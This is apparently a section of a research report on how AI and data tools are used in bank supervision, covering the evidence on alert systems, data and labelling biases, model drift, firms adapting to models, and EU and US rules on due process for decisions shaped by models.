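The study covers 1,285 banks and other lenders to companies, of which 204 had at least one such contact between 2010 and 2022. Degryse and colleagues compared each contacted bank over the following two years with banks that had never been contacted or had not been contacted yet. The contacted banks reported about 20% more problem loans, so a bank with problem loans of 3% of its assets would report about 3.6%. They also set aside about 20% more for expected losses. Their capital and total lending did not clearly change.

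One objection is that alerts aren't random. The tool is meant to flag banks heading for trouble, and such banks would probably report more bad loans later even if nobody contacted them. In that case, the study would show that the tool predicts well but would reveal little about the effect of supervision.

Degryse and colleagues found that problem loans at these banks moved much like those at other banks in the nine months before the contact, and began to rise almost immediately afterwards. They got similar results when they compared the contacted banks with others of similar size and condition, or with banks that the central bank contacted more than two years later. The last comparison is especially useful because both groups eventually gave the supervisor some reason for concern.

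More evidence comes from companies that borrowed from several banks at once. After being contacted, banks lowered their ratings of their riskiest borrowers, which brought those ratings closer to the ones other banks gave the same companies. This suggests that the contacted banks had been too optimistic. If the borrowers had become riskier, the other banks would probably have lowered their ratings too.

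These answers make the objection much weaker but don't remove it. A good early warning tool might detect trouble just before it appears in the loan figures, which would also produce a sudden rise right after the alert. If its tool uses a numerical threshold, the central bank could test this directly by comparing banks just above and just below the threshold. These banks should be nearly identical, except that only those above it would get a call.

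### What the banks did with their loans

Banks sometimes keep lending to a company that can't repay, because cutting it off would force them to admit a loss. After supervisors contacted banks, the banks reduced credit by 3% to 5% to companies behind on their payments, compared with other borrowers. They also charged these companies interest rates about a tenth higher and gave them loans around 15% shorter.

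Degryse and colleagues compared loans from different banks to the same company in the same quarter to separate the banks' decisions from the company's needs. Suppose a company borrows from banks A and B, and the central bank contacts only A. If the company needs less money, it will probably borrow less from both. If its loans from A fall by 6% and its loans from B by 2%, the difference of 4 percentage points is more likely to come from a change in A's lending decisions.

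Borrowers in arrears could not fully replace the lost credit elsewhere. Among them, those that depended one standard deviation more on contacted banks had about 1% fewer jobs and 1% less revenue. The average borrower had no clear loss. Whether the 1% losses were justified depends on how many of these companies could have recovered, which the study did not measure.

On-site inspections had much larger effects than the Brazilian alerts. Degryse and colleagues cite two studies in which inspections led banks to cut credit to unproductive companies by 20% and 60%. Inspectors can go through loans one by one, while few of the alerts concerned lending. The Brazilian results held when the researchers left out those few, so alerts about other matters seem to have made banks more careful with their loans in general.

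Degryse and colleagues call this moral suasion, meaning that a bank becomes more prudent because it learns what the supervisor thinks and how much the supervisor can see. The effect came mainly from cases handled by experienced supervisors and from banks in cities without a central bank office. These patterns suggest that the tool depends on people to explain its alerts and helps most where supervisors are far away.

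Other banks in the same town also reported 12% more problem loans after one of their neighbours had a contact. Degryse and colleagues see this as deterrence, but a local recession could produce the same pattern, because their estimate for the neighbours adjusts for national trends but not local ones. The spillover also means that the comparison group was partly affected, though the main results were similar when the neighbouring banks were excluded.

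About 60% of the concerns involved a failure to comply with regulations, and these cases accounted for most of the effect, so it is unclear whether banks would respond as much to an alert about a risk that breaks no rule. Supervisors in the United States had raised problems with the banks that failed in 2023, but this did not prevent the failures.

The effects in Brazil faded after 15 to 18 months. That may mean that banks returned to old habits, or that they had dealt with the loans in question. In either case, a single contact does not seem to change a bank permanently. The study cannot show how much the tool added, because it has no comparison with supervisors who chose which banks to contact without it. It also did not measure how many alerts were false alarms.

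### Companies that write for machines

Companies know that software also reads what they write. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, studied the public reports that US companies file with the SEC. They treated bulk downloads as a sign of machine readers, since people could hardly read so many documents.

Companies that could expect more machine downloads filed reports that were easier for software to process. When expected machine downloads were one standard deviation higher, reports were 0.24 standard deviations more machine-readable. Other downloads had no meaningful connection with machine readability. This comparison is between companies, so it can't show whether the expected downloads or the readability came first.

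A better test uses two lists of negative words. Researchers had long measured a report's tone by counting words from a general dictionary developed at Harvard. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald published a list designed for finance, which investors' software and academic studies widely adopted. After that, a company that wanted software to rate its reports favorably would have to avoid the words on the new list.

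Companies that expected many machine readers started using fewer of those words only after 2011, and their use of the Harvard words did not change in the same way. This is a difference-in-differences comparison between word lists instead of firms. If these companies had simply become more positive, they should have used fewer words from both lists.

Another explanation remains possible, because the new list was designed for finance and may be better at picking up real bad news. If business improved more after 2011 at the companies with many machine readers, their reports would contain fewer words from the list even if the companies weren't trying to influence how software rated them. In the published version, Cao and colleagues (2023) added a second test based on BERT, a language model available since 2018, which also supported their explanation. Negative tone fell more at companies that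 had more to gain from a better tone or less to lose by adjusting it.

Managers may adapt their voices too. Cao and colleagues used software to measure emotion in calls with investors and found that managers sounded more positive and excited at companies with more machine readers.

Investors used most of these machine readers, so the study does not show that firms write differently for supervisors' software. But supervisors use similar methods and may read the same annual reports. A report that is easier to process helps everyone, but a company that replaces "we may face losses" with a phrase that software scores as neutral improves its score without reducing its risk. Firms that know a supervisor's model may also adapt in other ways.

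### Chinese studies and the problem of measuring AI

Recent Chinese studies follow many more firms and examine technology closer to today's, but their results are hard to interpret, and two from 2025 seem to contradict each other. Pan, Yi and Bai (2025), in *How Big Data Applications Curb Corporate Violations*, found that companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen that made more use of big data broke the rules less often between 2010 and 2020. *Does Digital Transformation of Enterprises Help with Regulation?* examined Chinese listed companies from 2011 to 2022 and found that the more digital ones had more recorded violations.

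The second study's explanation for its surprising result is that digital companies were less inclined to break the rules, but regulators were much more likely to catch them when they did. The number of recorded violations is roughly the number committed multiplied by the share detected, so it can rise even when a company commits fewer. If a company commits 10 violations and regulators detect 30% of them, 3 are recorded. If it then commits only 8 but regulators detect half, 4 are recorded.

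This does not settle which study is right, because nobody can count the violations that regulators missed. Researchers can only separate firms' behaviour from regulators' detection by making assumptions about both. The Brazilian results also need careful reading, because the rise in reported bad loans there probably reflected more honest reporting rather than worse loans.

Measuring the technology is just as difficult. Yu studied risk-taking at 42 listed Chinese banks from 2011 to 2024 and measured financial technology with a city-level index built from search-engine data. Such an index can reflect local interest in financial technology, but it can't show whether a particular bank used a given tool. *Digital innovation as a bank risk mitigator* used a more careful index, compiled by hand for 391 Chinese banks from 2009 to 2018. More innovative banks took fewer excessive risks, and this held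 under several methods for ruling out other causes. But the index covers innovation in general, much of which has nothing to do with compliance.

Another common approach is to count words about technology in firms' annual reports. A bank can write about AI without using it, and the American evidence suggests that companies choose their words partly to suit the software that will analyze their reports. An index built from these counts may therefore reflect a bank's marketing as well as its use of technology.

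Some Chinese researchers avoid the problem by studying systems that the government introduced. In *Digital Upgrading of Tax Administration and Disclosure Violations by Listed Companies*, Niu, Wang and Yu studied the staggered introduction of a national digital tax system and found that listed companies had fewer recorded disclosure violations afterwards. This design is stronger because companies had no say in when the system arrived. Better data should also have made violations easier to detect, so the fall in recorded violations is reassuring.

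Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Digital Intelligence Affects the Supervision of State Assets*, studied an online system through which the Chinese government monitors companies it owns. Companies in the pilot later got better results from mergers and acquisitions than other state-owned companies. However, a government can advise a company it owns and influence its plans in ways a bank supervisor normally can't. Neither system was a tool of financial supervision.

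Researchers have begun to study AI itself. In *Artificial Intelligence and Risk-Taking in Banking*, Dragan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a measure of how intensively major listed Chinese banks used AI from 2013 to 2024, to study the effect of AI use on the banks' risk-taking and stability. Whether AI helps a bank follow the rules is a different question.

To answer that question, researchers would need to know when each firm started using a specific compliance tool and how much its staff relied on it. They would also need an outcome that doesn't depend on how well the tool detects problems. South Korea's shared system for detecting telephone scams could be a good place to start, because victims often report scams themselves. If institutions joined such a system in random order, the authority could compare losses at those already using it with losses at those still waiting.

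## What limits do reviewers report?

Reviewers of RegTech mostly report practical limits: poor data, few confirmed cases of wrongdoing, models that go out of date or that nobody can explain, old computer systems and too few skilled staff. Much of the research they draw on did not test the tools in real use. The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann add that firms respond to supervision, so a model of their past behaviour may stop working once supervisors act on it. Better data alone would not solve this problem.

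### What the reviews are based on

In a systematic review, researchers collect studies by a stated procedure that others can repeat. Grassi and Lanfranchi searched a database of academic publications for work since 2009 on technology in financial regulation and got 1,952 results. They kept 141 after reading the titles and abstracts. Most of the papers they discarded were about other industries or mentioned technology and regulation without connecting them. They then read the introductions and conclusions of those 141 and kept 74.

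El Harras and Salahddine used a similar procedure to select 33 papers from 2020 to 2024 on money laundering and terrorist financing. Yildirim selected 48 articles on the financial industry as a whole for a 2023 master's thesis, *Exploring the Trends, Challenges, and Opportunities of Regulatory Technology (RegTech)*.

These totals overstate how much evidence there is on AI. According to Grassi and Lanfranchi, academic work up to 2014 was almost entirely about XBRL, a standard for tagging each figure in a financial report so that software can recognise it. They call the RegTech literature fragmented and expect more quantitative studies as data become available.

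About 64% of the papers El Harras and Salahddine reviewed were quantitative and 27% were qualitative, but not all the quantitative papers tested a tool in use. One surveyed 160 professionals at eight Indonesian banks, who strongly endorsed RegTech, and another used simulated transactions. El Harras and Salahddine acknowledge that they lack direct evaluations of real implementations, and that much of the available data is "theoretical or simulation-based".

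The reviewers' conclusions are more confident than their evidence allows. They say that combining several technologies produces stronger results than using one alone, but showing this would require testing the technologies separately and together on the same task. They also rely on a few striking figures, each from a single study. In one study, AI models cut false alarms by 30% and improved the detection of high-risk cases by 25%. In another, a model tested at DNB, a Norwegian bank, cut manual reviews by 51% and detected 80% of suspicious cases. The DNB result is useful because it comes from a bank, but it can't include money laundering that nobody had noticed.

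El Harras and Salahddine accepted only journal articles and conference papers. This excludes central banks' working papers and project reports, such as those on Aurora and Hertha, which contain some of the most careful tests. Journals also tend to favor successful results, and a bank that abandons a tool after a disappointing trial has little reason to write about it.

The review *Network Analytics for Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) reran many of the methods it covered on the same two public data sets and published the code. This makes the comparison much fairer. But one data set consists of Bitcoin transactions and the other of payments simulated by IBM, so the results are a weak guide to how the methods would perform on a bank's customers.

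Some claims come from people with something to sell, or are too vague to check. Yildirim repeats a forecast that RegTech would handle more than half of all regulatory compliance by 2026. Even though 2026 is nearly over, the forecast can't be checked because there is no agreed way to measure a share of "all regulatory compliance". In GRC 20/20's *Navigating the RegTech Universe*, an industry analyst warns that people still do much of the work in some products sold as AI. A buyer could check for this by submitting several thousand documents at once in the middle of the night and timing the answers.

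### Why so few tests use real data

Like the teams behind Aurora and Hertha, money-laundering researchers often have to use synthetic payments because banks can rarely share real ones. *TransXion* (2026) quotes an earlier paper's conclusion that no real public data exist for comparing banks' anti-money-laundering methods. *AMLNet* (2025) points out that this makes it hard to compare systems or judge how effective they are. If two suppliers each report 90% recall on their own data, a bank can't tell which product is better.

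The newest tools have the same problem. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) tests language models that help sort alerts, mainly on a synthetic set of more than 16 million transactions and 20,000 alerts. The set's creators fitted a statistical model to confidential data from Spar Nord, a Danish bank, and used it to generate the records. The alerts should therefore resemble a real bank's more closely than invented ones would, but they will also leave out what the bank's system overlooked.

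Other data sets leave out details an investigator would want. *Hybrid Data can Enhance the Utility of Synthetic Data* (2025) notes that a JP Morgan data set omits whether a customer paid online or in person, as well as an account's age and type of business. A model trained on it can't learn that a payment is odd for a bakery but normal for a car dealer.

Östman, Callisen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AMLgentex*, a project by AI Sweden and two Swedish banks, that synthetic data often oversimplify the task of detecting money laundering. In reality, labels are uncertain, launderers try to avoid detection, habits change, and each bank sees only part of the network. Their software lets researchers add these difficulties to the data, for example by mislabelling a tenth of the crimes as legitimate, and measure how much worse each model performs. This would show which models are most sensitive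 to such errors, but not how many labels are wrong at an actual bank.

The BIS Innovation Hub has called for field trials, which could provide more evidence. In a trial, a bank could mix the alerts from its old and new systems and have investigators review them without knowing which system raised each one. The bank would also need to review some payments that neither system flagged.

### Poor and scattered data

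A model that receives wrong or incomplete figures will still produce a score. *AI for Risk-Based Supervision*, a World Bank paper (Dohotaru, Prisacaru and colleagues, 2025), attributes poor supervisory data mostly to how authorities collect it. Many still receive firms' reports by email. Some have no common reporting standards, or nobody responsible for data quality. When each department designs its own forms, firms report similar figures several times, and the versions may not match.

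Dohotaru and colleagues also criticise reporting by template, in which a firm fills in totals on a fixed form. Two banks might each report €100 million of property loans, one having lent €100,000 to each of 1,000 households and the other €50 million to each of two developers. The template shows the same total for both, so a model can't use it to detect that the second bank could lose half the money if one borrower failed. Dohotaru and colleagues say authorities will gain little from AI without more detailed records.

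Supervisors may be unable to get the records they need, even when those records are accurate. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, describe barriers to sharing data between countries, between authorities in one country, and even between departments of one central bank. They write that in 2008 nobody had an overview of the whole market for structured credit, the securities built from bundles of loans that were central to the crisis. Each authority could have had accurate data about its own banks without knowing the total across the market.

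### Learning from past enforcement

Supervised learning needs examples of what it is meant to predict, and supervisors have few. Danielsson and Uthemann cite one count in which a typical OECD country has a systemic banking crisis in one year out of 43. A model trained on 20 years of data from one such country would have, on average, less than half a crisis year to learn from.

Misconduct is more common, but the records contain only detected misconduct. The labels therefore depend on where inspectors looked as well as on what firms did.

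For example, suppose a supervisor oversees two groups of 1,000 firms, and 10% of the firms in each group break the rules. The supervisor inspects group A twice as often as group B, perhaps because group A's firms are closer to the office. It picks firms at random within each group, and an inspection always uncovers any misconduct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Firms that break the rules | 100 | 100 |
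| Firms inspected | 400 | 200 |
| Offenders caught | 40 | 20 |
| Offenders caught, as a share of all firms | 4% | 2% |
| Offenders caught, as a share of inspected firms | 10% | 10% |

An analyst now trains a model on all 2,000 firms, labelling the 60 caught firms as offenders and the rest as honest. The model rates firms in group A as twice as risky as those in the other group, although an inspector who visited one more firm would be equally likely to find misconduct in either group.

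Acting on the model's predictions can then produce data that appear to confirm its mistake. If the supervisor divides next year's 600 inspections in proportion to predicted risk, group A gets 400 again and the same pattern returns. If it assigns all 600 to group A because the model rates that group as riskier, it will catch about 60 offenders in A and none in B, and a model trained on that year's results would treat B as safe.

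An ordinary test wouldn't reveal the error, because the analyst would check the model against other past records that contain the same bias. Removing the group labels from the data may not help. If most firms in group A are in the capital, the model can use their addresses instead.

One remedy is to train only on inspected firms, which gives the correct 10% for both groups here. But this works only because inspections within each group were random. If inspectors had chosen the 200 most suspicious firms in group B and caught 40 offenders, group B would look twice as risky as group A.

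Random inspections provide better labels, but they use up inspections and produce reliable results slowly. Suppose the supervisor sets aside 100 of its 600 inspections and picks 50 firms at random from each group. It should find about five offenders in each, but it could easily find three in one and seven in the other by chance. It would have to combine several years of results before drawing conclusions, and rarer kinds of misconduct would take longer.

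Supervisors don't seem to rank bias and discrimination highly as risks yet. In the World Bank's 2025 survey of 27 authorities in emerging and developing economies, only a small group placed them among their five main risks. Boeddu, Feyen and colleagues, who report the results in *Artificial Intelligence for Financial Sector Supervision* (2025), suggest that many authorities are at too early a stage to have fully assessed them.

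### When the world changes

A model can also start out accurate and become inaccurate later. When interest rates are near zero, a sound bank might pay depositors 0.2% and a weak one 1.5%, because it has to offer more to attract money. A model trained on data from that period could learn to flag any bank paying over 1% as in danger. When market rates rise to 4%, sound banks may pay 2.5%, and the model will flag nearly all of them.

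This kind of drift is easy to spot because the number of flags jumps. The analyst can fix it by measuring how much more each bank pays than its competitors. Drift that lowers the number of flags is more dangerous because the drop may be mistaken for an improvement.

Boeddu and colleagues recommend continuously monitoring and recalibrating models as markets and rules change. But an analyst who retrains a model has to choose how many years of data to use. Ten years of data may reflect conditions that no longer exist, while the past two years may include very few failures.

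Some of the drift comes from the supervisor. If a new accounting rule makes banks recognise losses earlier, reported bad loans will rise even though no borrower is worse off. Staff who know about the change can adjust for it, but the model's data will show only a rise in bad loans.

### Scores without reasons

In the World Bank survey, 19 of the 27 authorities listed a lack of transparency among their top five risks, more than listed any other risk. Data security and cyberattacks ranked higher overall because the authorities that chose them tended to place them nearer the top. One expert Boeddu and colleagues interviewed said that even the companies that make AI tools often can't explain how their algorithms work.

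A weak explanation makes other faults harder to catch. Suppose a bank reports its capital in millions of euros where the form asks for thousands. A simple rule would produce the message "capital ratio 0.01%", and anyone on the team would suspect a typing error. A neural network that combines 200 indicators might give only a risk score of 0.93. Staff would then have to search all the inputs for a mistake or start questioning a healthy bank.

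An authority doesn't need a full account of how a model works if the model only chooses which loan files an inspector reads first, because the inspector can judge each file directly. The authority needs a much fuller account when the model's score is the main reason for treating a bank differently. Running a simpler model alongside the complex one can help, because staff can then examine the cases where the two disagree widely.

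### Old systems and scarce skills

The World Bank survey asked authorities to name their five biggest barriers to using AI in supervision. These were the six with the highest scores:

| Barrier | All authorities (27) | African authorities (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Data privacy and security | 18 | 9 |
| Skills and readiness of staff | 18 | 12 |
| Training, testing and explaining models | 14 | 9 |
| Fitting AI into existing systems | 14 | 10 |
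| Finding suitable suppliers | 11 | 9 |
| Getting high-quality data | 11 | 8 |

Subtracting the African figures from the totals shows that nine of the ten authorities outside Africa named privacy and security, but only two had trouble finding suppliers. Data quality ranks surprisingly low, given how much Dohotaru and colleagues stress it. Only about 11% of the authorities had adopted AI for core supervision, and an authority that has never built a model may not yet know what is missing from its data.

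Old systems are hard to combine because they were built separately. The licensing department may list a bank by name, the complaints department by a number and the inspectors by its pre-merger name. Somebody must match these records before a model can use them together. Boeddu and colleagues found that some promising prototypes went no further because the authority lacked the data systems, computing power or staff to train them for regular use.

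The tools that reached daily use tended to build on processes that were already sound. One authority added an outlier-detection model to a monitoring process that had run for several years. Another built a chatbot to answer questions about a risk assessment method that staff had already tested. This is a reason for authorities to start with tasks they do well, even if a tool would seem more valuable where they are struggling.

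The cloud can supply the missing computing power, but the law may prevent an authority from using it. About 37% of those surveyed called legal limits on cloud use a moderate or major barrier, and the same share reported no barrier. One authority couldn't fully explore generative AI because it didn't know which country the provider would store its data in.

Specialists in data and AI are expensive to hire. Danielsson and Uthemann cite a median salary of $901,000 for them at US banks in 2022. That figure presumably refers to senior people, but a public authority would struggle to pay anything close to it. Most of the authorities that Boeddu and colleagues interviewed were focusing on training their existing staff. One had placed data scientists inside supervisory teams so that each group could learn the other's work.

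An authority that buys its tools still needs expertise. Nine of the 17 African authorities listed a lack of staff who could assess suppliers' products among their main risks. Heavy use of the tools could worsen this shortage over time, because junior supervisors learn to recognise bad loans by reading many loan files. If software reads the files for them, fewer people will be able to tell when the software is wrong.

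### When firms respond to the model

In 1974 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when an authority uses them for control. Danielsson and Uthemann apply this idea to AI, together with Robert Lucas's similar argument that people make decisions based partly on the rules in force, so patterns recorded under old rules may not hold after the rules change.

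Suppose past data show that banks with more than 30% of their funding in short-term loans often got into trouble. A supervisor trains a model on this pattern and demands more capital from the banks it flags. Some banks respond by switching to longer-term loans, which makes them safer. Others repay their short-term loans just before the quarterly report and borrow again the following week. Both kinds of bank now report 25% short-term funding, so the model rates them the same.

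Unlike drift, which would happen even if the model were never used, this failure happens because banks respond to the model's use. Tests on past data can't detect this weakness, because the banks in those data were not yet responding to the model.

Firms can use AI to find ways around rules. *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) gives the example of the leverage ratio, which limits how much a bank can borrow relative to its capital. A bank's software could search for contracts, perhaps derivatives, that have the same economic effect as borrowing but that the rule treats differently. Grassi and Lanfranchi quote a warning from the EU's securities regulator that firms might learn what triggers a flag and arrange their reports to avoid it. American companies already seem to word their public reports with software in mind.

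Crises make the problem worse. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that financial institutions try to make profits on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and to survive on the remaining day. A model trained mostly on the ordinary days learns little about how banks behave in a crisis. And because supervisors guard against a repeat of the last crisis, the next one tends to start in areas they aren't watching, where nobody thought to collect data.

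They don't conclude that supervisors should avoid AI. They rate its suitability for different tasks by six criteria, three of which appear here:

| Task | Data | Objectives | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, compliance and consumer protection | Ample | Clear | Small |
| Routine risk management and forecasting | Ample | Mostly clear | Moderate |
| Failure of a small bank | Limited | Clear | Moderate |
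| Failure of a large bank, or severe market turmoil | Rare | Complex | Severe |
| Global crisis | Very rare or none | Complex and conflicting | Very severe |

This is an argument from economic theory and history, not a test of supervisors' models. It is most convincing for the last two rows, and it fits machine learning's poor record in forecasting national banking crises. The first row seems too optimistic. Banks have plenty of payment data but few confirmed crimes, and fraudsters change their methods when a bank starts blocking them. Such failures can also occur in routine supervision, although supervisors have more chances to notice and correct them there.

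### Shared models and shared mistakes

When one inspector misjudges a type of loan, the mistake affects the banks that inspector visits. If every inspector relies on the same model, a mistake in the model affects all banks, and so becomes "systemic, not idiosyncratic", in Danielsson and Uthemann's words.

The problem is greater if supervisors and firms use the same product. Suppose a bank's software underestimates the risk of lending to hotels. The supervisor checks the bank's estimates with the same software, which makes the same error. Because the two results agree, both sides conclude that the estimates are correct.

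Firms with similar models may also act at the same time. If they all decide that a bond has become too risky, they will all try to sell it and find few buyers. Danielsson and Uthemann expect only a handful of suppliers to be able to afford the most advanced models. In a later article for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), they add that even models from different suppliers can produce the same result at the same time if they are trained on overlapping data and updated at about the same time.

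Trading programs can amplify a fall in prices without using AI. In October 1987 the US stock market fell by more than 20% in one day. Danielsson and Uthemann attribute the crash to programs that sold shares as prices fell, which pushed prices down further and caused more selling.

Similar models can also calm a market. If they all predict that a shock will pass, they will buy what others are selling in panic. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, expect AI to smooth out small shocks and amplify large ones, which would make the market's behaviour on ordinary days a poor guide to how risky the system is.

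Sharing can also help a small authority that may be unable to build a good model alone, and a common tool can help supervisors treat similar banks alike. The risk from sharing depends on how similar the models' errors are. Authorities could measure that by testing several models on the same past cases and checking whether they fail on the same ones.

### What supervisors can do

Retraining can teach a model how firms react to policy changes if the data include earlier ones. If a country has changed its capital rules four times, a model can compare what banks did before and after each change. Danielsson and Uthemann accept this, but the model still has no examples to learn from when the supervisor tries something new. Firms may also adapt faster than the labels needed for retraining become available. A bank can rearrange its funding within a quarter, but it may take years to find out whether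 the new arrangement was safe.

Random inspections help here too, because a firm that has learned how to avoid being flagged can still be selected at random. They also directly test the model. If inspectors find as many problems at randomly chosen firms with low risk scores as at those with high scores, the model has stopped working, even if it performed well on old data.

Danielsson and Uthemann recommend that authorities take advice from several suppliers on important questions, use models that differ from those of the firms they supervise, and insist on stated error rates. For example, a supervisor could use three models that each miss 20% of troubled banks and wrongly flag 5% of sound ones, and review any bank that at least one model flags.

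| | Troubled banks missed | Sound banks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Three models with identical errors | 20% | 5% |
| Three models with independent errors | 0.8% | 14.3% |

Fully independent models would almost eliminate the misses but produce nearly three times as many false alarms. Real models will be only partly independent. Models from three suppliers may not be very independent if the suppliers all train them on the same enforcement records, since each will learn the same bias. It may be more useful to combine models that rely on different evidence, such as accounts, market prices and customers' complaints.

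People can reason about events that have no precedent. Danielsson and Uthemann's examples of creative solutions to past crises include Sweden's in 1992, when the authorities separated bad loans from the healthy parts of banks.

 

But they doubt that keeping a person in charge is enough. Staff who have seen a model succeed at many simple tasks may come to trust it with harder ones, where it has less evidence to use. Supervisors can also make the same mistakes as each other without any software. ECB researchers found a common element in supervisors' judgements, which could include shared errors as well as shared insight. Human judgement is most useful as a check when supervisors base it on evidence the model didn't use, such as a conversation with a bank's managers.

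Danielsson and Uthemann also propose filling the gap in the data by connecting supervisors' systems directly to firms' systems. Supervisors could then query how the firms' systems would react to a given shock or a new rule, and combine the responses to see, for example, whether many firms would sell the same bonds. This would provide information that past data can't, but a firm could adjust its system to produce reassuring responses, and managers might overrule the system in a real crisis. The Bank of England ran a similar exercise in 2024, in which firms could change their plans as an imaginary crisis developed. Supervisors could test such responses by comparing them with what the firms do the next time markets fall sharply.

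## Who answers for a decision that an automated tool has shaped?

The authority that makes a decision answers for it, whatever software its staff used, and a bank answers for its own compliance even if the failure was in a tool it bought from a vendor. When a supervisor fines a bank, the bank can demand reasons, a hearing and a court review. It has much less protection at the earlier steps, where a model is most likely to be involved, and it may never learn that a model flagged it.

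### From a flag to a fine

Suppose an anomaly detection model compares large euro area banks and flags one whose capital has grown much faster than its peers'. The bank has counted newly issued shares as top-quality capital without first getting the ECB's permission, which is a breach of EU law. The case could then go through four steps:

| Step | Who decides | What the bank learns | How it can object |
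|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | An analyst, who follows it up or dismisses it | Usually nothing | It can't |
| Query | The supervisory team | The concern, but not necessarily the model's role | By explaining its figures |
| Inspection | The ECB, in a formal decision | What the inspectors will examine, and why | In court |
| Fine | The ECB, in a formal decision | The objections, the evidence and the reasons | At a hearing, then in court |

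The query has no legal force, but it can change what a bank does, as follow-ups to automated alerts did in Brazil. A bank that thinks such a query is mistaken has no decision to challenge in court.

In *PNB Banka AS v European Central Bank* (2022), a Latvian bank asked the General Court to annul an ECB decision to inspect it. The issues included the ECB's duty to give reasons and what kind of evidence can justify an inspection. In such a challenge, an authority whose only reason for inspecting was a high score from a model would have to defend that score.

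### Choosing where to look, or supplying the grounds

The model helped the supervisor decide where to look, but the evidence for the breach is in the bank's own records. Once the inspectors have found the share documents and confirmed that nobody asked for permission, the bank would gain little by proving that the model was unreliable.

Now suppose the supervisor raises the bank's capital requirement because a model estimates that the bank would lose €400 million in a recession. The estimate is part of the grounds for the increase. If the model is wrong, the requirement may be wrong too, so the bank needs to know how the model produced the estimate.

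A simple way to distinguish these cases is to ask whether the evidence in the file would still support the measure without the model's output. If it would, the tool only set a priority.

Some tools fall in between, because they limit the decisions that people formally make. Under the ECB's "constrained judgement", for example, a bank with a poor automated score might not be able to get a good final score, however well it argues its case.

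Tools that only set priorities can also be unfair if they direct inspectors to one group of firms more often than the group's conduct justifies. An offender in the group can rarely use this unfairness as a defence, because it did break the rules. Honest firms in the group have a stronger complaint, since they bear the burden of the extra inspections, but they have no obvious way to bring it.

### The duty to give reasons

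The ECB partly lost three of the first four court cases over its fines because it had not explained how it calculated the amounts. In 2018 it fined three companies in the Crédit Agricole group for counting shares as top-quality capital without permission. The fines were €4.3 million, €300,000 and €200,000, according to Agence Europe's *First General Court judgments on pecuniary penalties imposed by ECB*. The largest was 0.015% of turnover, compared with a legal maximum of 10%.

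The General Court agreed that the companies had broken the rule but annulled the fines, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court delivers its first four judgments* (2020). *Crédit Agricole Secures Annulment of Sanctions Imposed by ECB*, a summary by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, reports that the ECB had not described its method for setting the amounts, how serious it considered the breach or how much weight it gave to mitigating circumstances. The ECB had also left out the size of the bank, which it said was a particularly important factor.

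A bank would ask which inputs a model used, how much each one counted and how they produced the result. If an authority let a neural network propose the size of a fine and could not answer those questions, it would be in much the same position as the ECB was in 2020.

But winning such a case may not be worth much. In July 2022 the European Central Bank (2022) fined Crédit Agricole again for the same breach, this time €4.275 million. After four years, the bank had saved €25,000 on the largest fine, before legal costs.

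A second set of rulings concerned the formula for how much each euro-area bank pays into a fund for dealing with failing banks. An EU agency, the Single Resolution Board, calculates the payments. The General Court annulled its calculations for several French and German banks because the agency had not given adequate reasons (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Calculation of the 2021 ex ante contributions to the Single Resolution Fund*, 2023). So an authority can't defend a figure just by saying that it came from a formula.

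A bank's contribution depends partly on how risky it is compared with other banks, whose data are confidential. In an earlier case about the fund, in 2021, the Court of Justice accepted that the agency could keep individual banks' data secret, but required it to give a bank enough information, for example in aggregated form, to understand how its contribution was calculated. A supervisor whose model compares a bank with its peers faces the same problem and could take the same approach. For example, it could tell the bank that its capital grew by 30% while the median peer's grew by 4%, without naming any of the peers.

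### Hearings and files

*Article 22 Due process for adopting supervisory decisions* (2013), part of the EU law that made the ECB a bank supervisor, requires the ECB to let those concerned be heard before it takes a supervisory decision. The ECB can base the decision only on objections they have been able to comment on. If a model's estimate is one of the grounds, the bank should therefore be able to dispute it.

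As an exception, the ECB can take a provisional decision and hear the bank afterwards when urgent action is needed to prevent significant damage to the financial system. This exception could become more important as early warning models improve, because a prediction that a bank will collapse within days may itself make the case look urgent. The bank could then dispute the prediction only after the ECB had acted on it.

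The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority has to follow similar rules before it imposes a fine. The European Union's *Article 24 Hearing of persons subject to proceedings* (2024) also entitles the firm to see the authority's file, except for other people's business secrets. Access is only useful if the file is complete. If staff record that "the bank was selected for review" but don't keep the score, the data behind it or the version of the model, nobody can later reconstruct why the case began. A software supplier may also argue that its model is a business secret. Banks and supervisors dispute access to files even when no AI is involved. The General Court's *Satabank v ECB* (2023) concerned a Maltese bank that had been denied access to a file.

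The United States has comparable protections for formal orders. Under section 1818 of title 12 of the US Code, a federal banking regulator must normally serve a bank with a notice setting out the facts before ordering it to stop an unsafe practice. A hearing generally follows 30 to 60 days later, and the bank can ask a federal appeals court to review the final order. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the court can set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious" or that lack substantial evidence. An order based solely on a risk score with no facts behind it would probably fail that test. Regulators can also issue temporary orders that take effect immediately, and the bank then has ten days to ask a court to suspend them.

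But American supervisors settle most concerns informally, through ratings and private requests to management. As in Europe, a model usually has the most influence at the start of the process, before the bank gets its strongest rights at the end.

### What the EU's AI Act adds

The AI Act (European Union, 2024) does little to fill this gap. Its strictest rules for permitted uses apply to "high-risk" systems, which must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include assessing individuals' creditworthiness and some kinds of police work but not rating the soundness of banks.

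The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explains which of many related tools the Commission would classify as high-risk. The table combines these draft classifications with the text of the Act.

| Use of the tool | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Finding fraud in loan applications | No, if that is its main purpose |
| Checking for money laundering | No, unless it also assesses creditworthiness |
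| Calculating the capital that EU law requires of banks and insurers | No |
| Analysing reports of suspicious payments at a financial intelligence unit, as an administrative task | No |
| Profiling a person in a criminal investigation | Yes |

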